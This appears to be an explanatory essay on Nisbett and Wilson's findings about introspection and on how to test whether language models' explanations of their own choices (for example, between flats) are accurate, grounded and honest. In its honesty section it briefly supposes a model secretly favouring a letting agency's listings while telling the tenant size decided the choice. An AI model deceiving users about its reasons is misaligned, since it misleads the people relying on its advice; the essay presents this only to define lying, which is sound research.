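# Nisbett and Wilson's findings on introspection as a model for AI systems' explanations of their own decisions

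## The question and the distinctions it needs

Someone choosing between two flats can describe them to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask which to rent. The model will name one and, if asked why, give reasons, such as that the flat is larger and closer to the centre. Those reasons are a self-report, a statement by the model about what led to its own choice. They usually sound like the reasons a sensible person would give, but that does not show that the model based its choice on them. Anyone who wants to rely on the explanation, for instance to check the advice for bias, needs to know whether the model did.

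Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for half a century. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They argued that people, when asked for reasons, name whatever cause seems plausible, based on general beliefs about what causes what. On this view, people explain themselves correctly only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, and an outsider who knows the situation should explain the choice about as well as the person who made it.

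### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer piece by piece. To train the network, developers run it on enormous amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand choices between flats can give a model a new preference, even if none of the examples describes it.

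The adjustable numbers normally stay fixed while people use the model. The activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns the text into a prediction, differ with every text. When a model chooses a flat, the processing happens in its activations, which researchers with access to the model can record or alter partway through.

A model also has a context window, the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. In a fresh context window, it has no record of a previous conversation unless someone supplies one. This matters for testing self-reports because a model that explains itself right after choosing can read its own choice and work backwards from it, as any other reader of the conversation could. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by never asking for choices and explanations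 in the same context window.

The word "weight" has two meanings here. Engineers use it for the adjustable numbers in a network, while psychologists and economists use it for how much an attribute counts in a choice, as when a tenant puts a lot of weight on location. A network has billions of adjustable numbers, and no single one need correspond to how much an attribute counts. It is safest to call these numbers "network weights" and to keep "weight" on its own for attributes.

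### The decision rule and how to recover it

A decision rule is the way a person or model actually turns the features of a case into a choice. The simplest useful version is linear. Each option gets a value

$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight on that attribute, and the chooser takes the option with the higher $U$. A negative weight means that the chooser prefers less of the thing. The scores need a common scale, since otherwise nobody could compare a weight on square metres with a weight on kilometres, so researchers usually set the bottom of each attribute's range to 0 and the top to 1. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use this rule with five attributes and weights between −100 and 100.

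Nobody can look up the weights in a person's head, and a model does not keep them in a list either. Researchers estimate them from choices. For a pair of flats A and B, let $d_i$ be the difference between their scores on attribute $i$. Flat A wins when the weighted sum of the differences is above zero. A single choice therefore shows only which side of zero the sum fell on, and a great many combinations of weights would fit. Fifty choices between well-varied pairs leave far less room. The standard tool is logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of choosing A is

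$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_1d_1 + \dots + b_nd_n)}}$$

and searches for the coefficients $b_i$ that best fit the observed choices. When the sum is zero the formula gives even odds; as the sum grows, A becomes a near certainty. The overall size of the coefficients reflects how consistently the chooser follows the rule. Their proportions are what matter for the rule itself, and researchers stretch them to a convenient scale to get the revealed weights. With a language model they can do slightly better than count choices, because the network supplies a probability for each answer. Atkinson and colleagues feed those probabilities into the regression, on the ground that a 98% preference for A carries more information than a 52% one.

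The regression assumes that the chooser uses a linear rule. A chooser who rejects every ground-floor flat and then takes the largest of the rest would also get a set of fitted weights, but they would be misleading. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) fitted several shortcut rules alongside the full linear one and found that only a minority of participants used the linear rule. The regression also cannot detect an influence that the researcher left out. If a model tends to choose whichever flat comes first in the prompt, the weights on the five attributes will not show it.

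### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher has put a model through many choices between flats and recovered the revealed weights below. In a fresh context window the researcher then asks the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and it gives the reported weights. The last column comes from an outsider who has not seen any of the model's choices and writes down what renters ordinarily like. (All the numbers are invented.)

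| Attribute | Revealed weight | Reported weight | Outsider's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Ceiling height | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Floor | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Age of building | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Distance from centre | −60 | −50 | −60 |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. To compute it, we subtract each list's average from its entries. The average is 2 for the revealed weights and 14 for the reported ones. We then multiply the remainders pair by pair and add the products, which gives 7,760. Finally, we divide by the square root of the product of the remainders' sums of squares, 10,480 and 6,520, which gives about 0.94.

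The report has the sign of ceiling height wrong, even though that sounds close to perfect. The model mildly prefers low ceilings but reports a mild preference for high ones. Suppose flat A is larger than flat B by a tenth of the range, has ceilings higher by six tenths of the range, and is otherwise identical. By the revealed weights, A's advantage is 80 × 0.1 − 20 × 0.6 = −4, so the model recommends B. By the reported weights, it is 60 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.6 = 12, so a tenant who trusted the report would expect the model to recommend A.

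The correlation doesn't show the error because it compares each number with the average of its own list. Ceiling height's reported weight of 10 is below the reported average of 14, and its revealed weight of −20 is below the revealed average of 2, so this entry raises the correlation. Morris and colleagues also compute a simpler measure, the average absolute gap between the two lists. Here it is 20 points, and ceiling height has the largest gap, 30.

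A single correlation like the one above also deserves little trust because it is based on lists of only five numbers. Two unrelated lists of five random numbers will have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 roughly four times in ten. Researchers therefore pool results over many choosers or many kinds of choice.

### Accuracy, privileged access and grounding

Accuracy is how closely a self-report matches the decision rule. Many AI papers call this faithfulness. The report in the example is fairly accurate, with one error that could matter to a tenant.

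The outsider's guess, however, correlates with the revealed weights at about 0.95, against 0.94 for the model's report, and its average gap is 14 points against the model's 20. The model has therefore given no evidence of privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own decision rule beyond what an equally informed outside observer could reach. Nisbett and Wilson proposed essentially the same test for people, in which a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation. The model may still have privileged access, but its tastes are so ordinary that introspection and guesswork would produce much the same list. If the revealed weights had been strange, with a strong dislike of space and a fondness for long commutes, the outsider would have done badly, and an accurate report from the model would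 have been good evidence of access. This is why Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned their models on randomly generated weights, so that a model was as likely to end up preferring small flats as large ones.

How well a model's self-report compares with an outsider's account depends heavily on what the outsider knows. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model with an observer who has the same behavioural data, which is a stricter test than comparing it with someone guessing from common sense. But if the outsider has every choice and a computer, no self-report could do better, because the outsider could reproduce the revealed weights exactly by running the logistic regression that produced them. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, address this problem by defining introspection as a process that gives information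 about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. A model that could state its weights correctly in one reply would plausibly qualify if an outsider needed hundreds of test choices to find them.

A self-report is grounded if the decision process it describes causes it, so that a different process would have led to a different report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an example of an accurate report that is not grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard network design) because it learned that sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture. *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) gives a human example. Someone reads in a popular psychology book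 that people rely on the availability heuristic, judging how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, and correctly concludes that they are relying on it now, without having noticed themselves doing so.

To test the flat-choosing model for grounding, a researcher could fine-tune it until its revealed weight on ceiling height moved from −20 to 60, and then ask it to report the weight again. If the reported weight stayed at 10, that part of the report was not grounded, even if the other reported weights correlated well with the revealed ones. A rise to about 60 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the fine-tuning might have changed the rule and the report separately, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. They care whether reports are grounded because they expect grounded reports to hold up better in unfamiliar situations, where fixed facts a model has learned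 about itself may no longer apply.

A report can be accurate and grounded without showing privileged access. Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person's answer is accurate and depends on the fever, as grounding requires, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues use the example to criticize the definition in Comsa and Shanahan's (2025) *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, which requires only that a self-report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the internal state. A model does the equivalent of reading the thermometer when it concludes from its earlier recommendations in the context window that it must like large flats. Lindsey excludes such cases by separately requiring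 that the causal path run inside the model and not through text it has already produced.

Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still responds to the weight of the person on it. Similarly, a model could report decision weights that rise and fall with its real ones but are always too small. Atkinson and colleagues reserve "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and grounded.

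### Honesty

A self-report can be false and still honest, because honesty means saying what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the hearer to accept it as true. If the model's best answer about ceiling height is 10, and it gives 10, it is wrong but has not lied. Suppose instead that a letting agency has instructed the model to favour the agency's own listings. If the model can report this but tells the tenant that size was the deciding factor, it has lied, even though the tenant sees the same sort of plausible explanation in both cases.

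Psychologists call a false explanation confabulation when the speaker gives it honestly but has constructed it rather than drawn it from the process it describes. The term comes from work on patients with certain brain injuries. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that these patients believe the false reasons they give for their behaviour, so they are not lying.

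It is much less clear what would count as belief in a language model. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. This definition works reasonably well for facts about the world, such as the capital of France, but less well for the model's own decision rule, because the answer given without pressure is just another self-report. Comparing answers given with and without pressure would expose a model that changed its explanation under pressure, but not one that confabulated the same explanation every time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and that where they cannot, honesty has no working definition. The distinction still matters in practice. Training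 a model to be candid might lead it to disclose the agency's instruction, but would probably not correct the error about ceiling height, because the model may have no better answer to give.

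## What Nisbett and Wilson found and how they explained it

Social psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s often attributed participants' behavior to reasoning that the participants never reported. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, students took electric shocks of steadily increasing strength. Some first took a dummy pill that the experimenters said would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks ordinarily cause these symptoms, so the experimenters expected these students to blame the pill for them and tolerate stronger shocks. The students took four times as much current as the comparison group, but in interviews afterwards only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. A typical student explained that he used to build radios and had perhaps got used to shocks.

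Nisbett and Wilson collected many such cases. When experimenters explained the theory, participants tended to find it plausible and to suppose that other people had reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not. Nisbett and Wilson argued that even if the theory was wrong and the participants were right to reject it, the students' explanations were still inadequate, because the comparison between groups showed that the pill had made a difference and the explanations left it out.

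Other psychologists had already suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process. Their evidence came mainly from perception and memory. For instance, someone who can give their mother's maiden name usually cannot say how they retrieved it. Nisbett and Wilson thought this left two things unexplained. People answer fluently when asked why they took a job, even though they are stumped when asked how they remembered a name, and some of their answers about the job are surely right. A theory that denies people access to the process has to explain where those answers come from.

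### Influences that people denied

The oldest experiment they drew on was Norman Maier's, from 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Most then said something like "it just dawned on me". Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint.

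The third who credited the swinging cord may have had no insight into what had helped them. For some participants, Maier first twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless as a hint, and then gave the hint that worked. Every one of these participants credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. The decoy looks more like the solution, since both involve a weight on a cord. People who simply picked the event most like the solution would have answered as Maier's participants did, crediting the real hint when it was the only candidate and the decoy when both were available.

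Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small experiments on more ordinary judgments. In one, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to bring a particular word to mind later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs that Nisbett and Wilson tested raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited one as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

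Some of these explanations may have been true. If 20 of 100 students who had learned the pair said "Tide", about 10 of them would have said it anyway, and for those 10 a mother's choice of detergent could well be the reason. The experiment shows that the students as a group missed an influence, but not which of them it affected.

When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. To test whether these students had noticed the effect, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many people each pair had influenced by subtracting the number of students who gave the target without the cue from the number who gave it with the cue. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. If students could detect the effect, the ratio should have been close to 100% for every word. It ranged from 0 to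 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the pair had probably affected.

The stocking experiment, which became the best known, began as Nisbett and Wilson's unsuccessful attempt to influence people's opinions of clothes through smell. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 378 passers-by to choose the best of four different nightgowns, and another 52 to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the items on the right, choosing the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, many with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman.

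People could also get the direction of an influence wrong. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act cold and distrustful. In the cold version, he explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Average liking on an eight-point scale was 5.48 in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, and the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it.

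He might, of course, have smiled more when he was playing the warm teacher. The researchers therefore showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The difference in the main experiment must then have come from what the students heard. (This check could not cover the accent, since nobody can judge an accent from a silent tape.)

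The researchers asked 34 of the original students whether their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his attributes, and most said no. They asked another 56 whether the attributes had affected their liking. On average, students who had seen the cold version said his appearance, mannerisms and accent had all made them like him less. These students had apparently reversed cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the cold group might have been partly right, because his attributes might have been unattractive in themselves. But then the warm group, who reported no consistent effect of the attributes on their liking, would have been wrong.

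Sometimes people did not even notice that their opinion had changed, so they could hardly explain what had changed it. In a study by Goethals and Reckman, high-school students filled in a questionnaire that asked their views on busing pupils to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they discussed busing in groups where a fellow student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued against the rest of the group's view. Most of the students who had supported busing turned against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that they would check the answers against the questionnaire. The students who had originally supported busing recalled having opposed it, on average, while a control group remembered its earlier views accurately.

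### Influences that people imagined

In other experiments people named causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. Some students read the original text. Others read a version missing a graphic description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The average rating of the extract's emotional impact, on a seven-point scale, differed by less than a tenth of a point with or without either passage. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

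These reports are hard to defend by arguing that opposite effects on different readers cancelled out in the average. For the 86% to be right, the other 14% would have had to feel a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. Cancellation is more plausible for the description of the baby. Two thirds of its readers reported an effect, with about half of all its readers saying that it had increased the impact and about a fifth saying that it had reduced it.

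Another 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who had heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who had watched the film out of focus said the same of the focus, and Nisbett and Wilson describe this as their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy in subjects' reports. In a third experiment, 75 male students estimated how much electric shock they would accept. A promise that the shocks would do "no permanent damage" left the estimates unchanged, but most of the students who received it said it had affected them, usually by making them willing to take more.

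In an unpublished experiment by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky, sixty students guessed how the average student had behaved in each of three studies. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen individual had behaved. In some cases their guesses clustered tightly around that individual's behaviour, and in others the information had no such effect. The students who had this information reported relying on it moderately every time. The experiment is especially useful because the size of the influence varied. The students' reports did not change with it, so they lacked grounding.

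### Causal theories

These mistakes were systematic, and people who had not taken part in the experiments made similar ones. Latané and Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to people who had not taken part, they also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. The Updike readers who had not seen the deleted passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other readers wrongly reported. For the word pairs, outsiders' estimates of which cues would work correlated positively with the students' reports, although both correlated slightly negatively with the true effects.

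Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants and outside observers both relied on causal theories, which are general beliefs about what sort of thing causes what. People who explain their own response use such a theory to judge whether a given cause would plausibly lead to it, rather than consulting a memory of the process that produced it. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may simply have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that their six worst enemies had not been present. The check draws on private information, but it does not reveal what actually produced the enjoyment.

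Tversky and Kahneman had described a similar shortcut in judgments of probability. People estimate how likely someone is to be a librarian from how well the person fits their picture of a librarian, and ignore how few librarians there are. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people likewise judge causes by how well they fit the effect. The weave of a stocking fits the idea of a reason for liking it better than its place on a table does.

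Causal theories can come from several sources. Some are explicit cultural rules, as when a driver says that they stopped because the light was changing. Others are implicit, such as the assumption that someone is pleased because they were given flowers. People may also notice regularities in their own lives, such as being grouchy after every bad round of golf. Nisbett and Wilson are sceptical of this source, because other research had shown that people overlook strong correlations they do not expect and see expected ones that are not there. When no existing theory applies, people may invent a cause by looking for something with associations similar to those of the response. A theory from any of these sources may often be true but still lead to a wrong report when it does not apply to the case at hand.

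The account implies that people should be especially bad at detecting certain kinds of influence. The clearest examples are order, position and contrast effects, in which an object seems larger or better because of what came just before it. Nisbett and Wilson call these the mechanics of judgment, and they seem absurd as reasons for liking a nightgown. People should also overlook the influence of things that did not happen. Someone may correctly sense a colleague's dislike from a lack of friendliness but attribute the impression to a minor remark, because an absence is harder to call to mind. People should also tend to miss the influence of tone of voice and posture, since they have few words for them.

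People can underreport an influence of context when asked an open question and overreport the same influence when asked a direct one. A question about an object directs attention to the object, so people will rarely volunteer that their surroundings affected their opinion of it. But once someone asks about the surroundings, many such effects sound plausible, and people may report them even when they didn't occur, as happened with the power saw.

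People also expect large effects to have large causes. Insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed for an earlier study tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety and to overlook an overheated room or a cigarette before bed. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the same expectation encourages conspiracy theories, since it seems outrageous that someone as insignificant as Lee Harvey Oswald could change history. All these errors should get worse with time. As people forget what was actually present, they have to rely more on what is usually present, and their explanations should become more stereotyped.

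By the same reasoning, people should explain themselves correctly when the real cause is plausible and easy to call to mind, and few other plausible causes compete with it. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will dislike the stranger and know why. Nisbett and Wilson use this idea to explain a long-running dispute about learning. In a typical experiment, participants said whatever words came to mind, and an experimenter responded "uh huh" or "good" to a particular kind of word, such as plural nouns. Participants then said more words of that kind, and early investigators thought the participants did not know why. Later investigators found that, under thorough questioning, everyone who had learned could name the cause. Nisbett and Wilson point out that the cause was very easy to find in this experiment, since the experimenter's approval was virtually the only thing that happened.

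### The job-applicant experiment

If this account is right, people's reports in a single experiment should be accurate or inaccurate depending only on whether the real causes are plausible. Outside observers should be right and wrong about the same causes. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed an experiment to test both predictions.

Their participants, all women, read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, including a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. The experimenters varied five factors independently, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Four were details that the file either included or left out: that she was attractive, that she had an excellent academic record, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had once been in a serious car accident. For the fifth, the experimenters told some participants that they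 would meet this applicant and others that they would meet a different one.

Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients, and how intelligent and flexible the applicant was. Participants then reported on a seven-point scale how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers answered the corresponding questions without seeing a file. For example, they read "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive" and said how this would influence how much they liked the person.

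The true effect of a factor on a rating is the average rating among participants for whom the factor was present, minus the average among those for whom it was absent. For each kind of rating this gives five true effects, one per factor, to compare with the participants' average reports and with the observers' average answers. Nisbett and Bellows expected accurate reports for intelligence, because people share clear ideas about what indicates it. They expected poor ones elsewhere, partly because earlier research had found effects that few people would guess, such as a tendency to think better of someone one expects to meet. These are the correlations:

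| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' answers | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the observers' answers correlated with the true effects at 0.98, slightly higher than the participants' answers did. For the other three judgments, the observers did about as badly as the participants. Both groups identified the true causes when those causes were plausible, and otherwise gave much the same wrong answers.

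Each correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, so the individual figures are imprecise. If we treat the five factors as a random sample of possible influences on a reader, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.11 for flexibility runs from about −0.86 to 0.90, which rules out very little. The high figure for intelligence could also come largely from one obvious factor, the academic record, since any two lists that place the same item far above the other four will correlate strongly. The agreement between participants and observers is better supported, because it appears in all four judgments.

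Averaging also discards differences between people. If one reader liked the applicant more because she had spilled the coffee and another liked her less, both could have reported this correctly without the averages showing it. MacCoun (1983) reports in *In Search of Introspection* that Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found small but statistically significant accuracy in people's reports.

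### What counts as awareness

Nisbett and Wilson counted verbal reports as evidence of awareness only if participants were more accurate than outside observers. Before this experiment, psychologists commonly treated a correct report as proof of awareness. By that standard, a correlation of 0.94 would show that participants were aware of what had shaped their judgments of intelligence. But the observers reached 0.98 without reading the file or judging the applicant, so they had no judgment process of their own to be aware of. Whatever made them accurate could also have made the participants accurate.

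The intelligence result alone does not show that the participants lacked access to their own thinking, since access and a good theory would lead to nearly the same answers. The liking judgments are more revealing because the theory was wrong there. If the participants had access to the real causes, their reports should have differed from the observers' answers and been closer to the truth, yet the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.89. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded measure of access.

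Nisbett and Wilson used the criterion to reinterpret research on how much weight experts give to different pieces of information. In these studies, clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers assessed shares from figures such as growth potential. Researchers used regression to estimate the weights from the experts' judgments, then compared them with the weights the experts reported. A review by Slovic and Lichtenstein had found serious discrepancies, but Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost every study also found some agreement. They noted that clinicians and stockbrokers are taught how much each factor should count. An expert could report roughly the right weights by remembering that training, and could probably have done so before judging any cases.

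They therefore proposed what they called causal theory controls. A researcher should ask how much a stockbroker's reported weights improve the prediction of the revealed weights beyond what one could predict from a general theory. The theory might be the weights that the stockbroker was taught, or those the stockbroker would attribute to a colleague. One way to do this is to fit

$$w_i = a + b\,t_i + c\,r_i$$

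where $w_i$ is the revealed weight on factor $i$, $t_i$ the weight that the theory predicts and $r_i$ the reported weight. The coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers that the regression chooses to fit the data. If including $r_i$ adds nothing to the fit, the report contains no useful information beyond the theory, however well it correlates with the revealed weights on its own. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that studies with such controls might find little or no awareness, but they had no such study of experts to cite.

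A person's report can be more accurate than an observer's without showing that the person has access to the mental process behind their behavior. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish mental processes from mental content, such as sensations, memories, intentions and the current focus of attention, and they accept that people know their own content far better than others do. Someone who has always loathed being slapped on the back by strangers can explain their irritation better than an observer can, because they remember earlier occasions. An 18-year-old may correctly say that loud music made a party better where a 40-year-old observer would guess the opposite, because their subcultures have different theories about what makes a party good. So if a person is more accurate than an observer who has only a general description, the reason could be memory or culture rather than access to the process.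 Ruling those out requires an observer who knows more.

The same private knowledge helps to explain why the account feels wrong to people when they consider their own minds. They have information about themselves that nobody else has, and they easily mistake it for knowledge of their mental processes. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees, which appeared together with the idea of the pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had the image and that it may have helped, but they deny that it was the process by which he solved the problem. People rarely discover such mistakes in everyday life. Someone who blames stress for their insomnia can always find some stress, and if they sleep well in the most stressful week of the year, they can conclude that they were exhausted.

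### The argument and its concessions

The overall argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Experiments that vary one factor at a time can establish which factors influence people's judgments, whatever people say.
2. In the experiments above, people often denied factors that had influenced them and cited factors that had not.
3. Outside observers who knew only a description of the situation gave much the same answers, including the same errors.
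4. The best explanation is that both groups used shared causal theories, since the observers had no access to the participants' thinking.
5. Accurate reports need no other explanation, because causal theories are sometimes correct.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Their inference from shared errors to a shared source is persuasive for the judgments they tested, but the final step to a lack of direct access is weaker. If people can often be right about their reasons without direct access, their being right is no longer a reason to believe they have it. They could still have direct access, even if it isn't needed to explain the evidence.

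Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose the situations in their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Cases selected this way can show that errors happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary life. However, Nisbett and Wilson say they were "highly unsuccessful in this attempted bias". Most of the factors they expected to matter did not, many they expected to be irrelevant did, and their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This somewhat reduces the worry about selection. It also fits their theory, since two social psychologists would presumably share most of their culture's causal theories.

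They also concede that people who named another cause may often have been right that it mattered more. The factors that had an effect made a response two to four times as frequent, which leaves plenty of room for other influences. The people who denied the effect of position may have been afraid of looking foolish. That explanation is less convincing for the word pairs, because nobody looks foolish by admitting that "ocean" brought "Tide" to mind. Where the factor had no effect, participants may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. This seems a serious possibility in the film experiment, where the experimenter apologized for the poor viewing conditions just before asking whether they had affected the ratings.

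Nisbett and Wilson also say that the experiments do not show that people could never be accurate. To test that, a researcher would have to interrupt people in the middle of a judgment, tell them in advance to watch their own thinking, or coach them in how to do it. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that whatever access people have is not enough to produce accurate reports when someone questions them seconds or minutes later. This is weaker than the claim that people have "little or no direct access", and later quotations of the paper do not always distinguish the two. But it is still troubling for someone who wants to rely on an explanation, since people usually give their explanations after the event.

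### A new reading of the stocking experiment

Philosophers have often cited the stocking experiment as evidence that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this interpretation rests on two confusions. The first is that researchers have looked for knowledge of the causes of a mental process, when they should have looked for knowledge of the process itself. The second is that they have equated introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

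The point about targets is somewhat persuasive. Nisbett and Wilson did not know why position mattered, but they suggested that people had brought with them a habit of "shopping around", passing over early items in favour of later ones. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right, compares each pair with the one before, and finds that the last pair seems best. She could be fully aware of making these comparisons and of her impression of the last pair, without knowing that its position caused that impression. If she denied that position had influenced her, she would be mistaken about a cause, but her denial would not show that she was unaware of making the comparisons.

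Her explanation would still be wrong, however. If she told the interviewer that she chose that pair because it was sheerer, she was naming a difference that did not exist. Anyone who wants to know what her choice depended on needs to know its causes. Knowing that she accurately followed her own comparisons would not help them predict that she would pick a different pair if someone rearranged the table.

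Nisbett and Wilson had already proposed a similar mechanism. They thought that shoppers had judged what was plausible and that this had only felt like introspection, not that shoppers had looked inward and misread what they found. If so, the shoppers' errors are little evidence of how reliable introspection is when people actually use it. The 2025 objection therefore counts against the slogan that introspection is untrustworthy, but much less against the claim that people explain their choices by means other than introspection. The stocking experiment on its own is also weak support for that claim, because Nisbett and Wilson report no observers' guesses to compare with the shoppers' answers. The job-applicant experiment is stronger support. Participants who had read the whole file gave nearly the same answers as observers who had never seen it, and the objection about introspection's proper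 target does not explain why.

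## What later research on people revised

Critics soon asked whether participants could have known the right answers. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causality in a way that denied people access to it. In the job-applicant experiment, the researchers measured effects as differences between groups, but each participant read only one version of the file. She could not compare her rating with the one she would have given after reading another version, and a detail such as the spilled coffee may have affected her more or less than the average participant.

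Averaging alone, however, cannot make accurate reports look inaccurate. Suppose the coffee lowers liking by two points for half the readers and has no effect on the rest, for an average effect of −1. If every reader reports her own effect correctly, the average report is also −1. When the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, many readers must have been wrong. But averages can hide partial accuracy. If every reader overstates the harm by one point, half report −3 and half report −1. The average of −2 is wrong, but the readers who were more affected still report a larger effect. The small amount of accuracy in Smith and Miller's reanalysis suggests that people knew a little about themselves while sharing many of the same errors. Smith and Miller took it as clear evidence that participants had access to their mental processes.

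Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never define the processes that people supposedly cannot report, which makes the claim impossible to falsify. For example, the 1977 paper describes an acquaintance who said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson replied that this was only an intermediate result, and that he still could not say how he had retrieved his uncle's name. But one could say the same about any step that anyone reports, and if every correct report counts as a report of content, no report could ever show access to process. The prediction about observers is easier to test, because a researcher can compare participants' answers with observers' without first defining a process.

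### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had dismissed very different kinds of report under the single name of introspection. They thought that a psychologist who collects verbal reports needs a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs an object needs at least a rough theory of how the balance works. Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the information a person is currently attending to. People who think aloud while solving a problem can voice this information directly, or translate it into words if it is an image. Doing so should barely affect how they solve the problem. But if the experimenter asks for reasons, people may need information they would not normally attend to. They then have to infer an answer, which can change how they do the task.

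Questions asked after the event are even harder to answer. After a long series of trials, people remember little about any one of them, partly because the steps they repeat become automatic. A question such as "How did you do these tasks?" also calls for a general account, so people piece one together from whatever they can recall. Ericsson and Simon therefore consider how specific a report is. People can say that they divided a problem into subgoals without remembering doing so. They are much more likely to be remembering if they immediately name particular subgoals that suit the problem and match other evidence of how they solved it.

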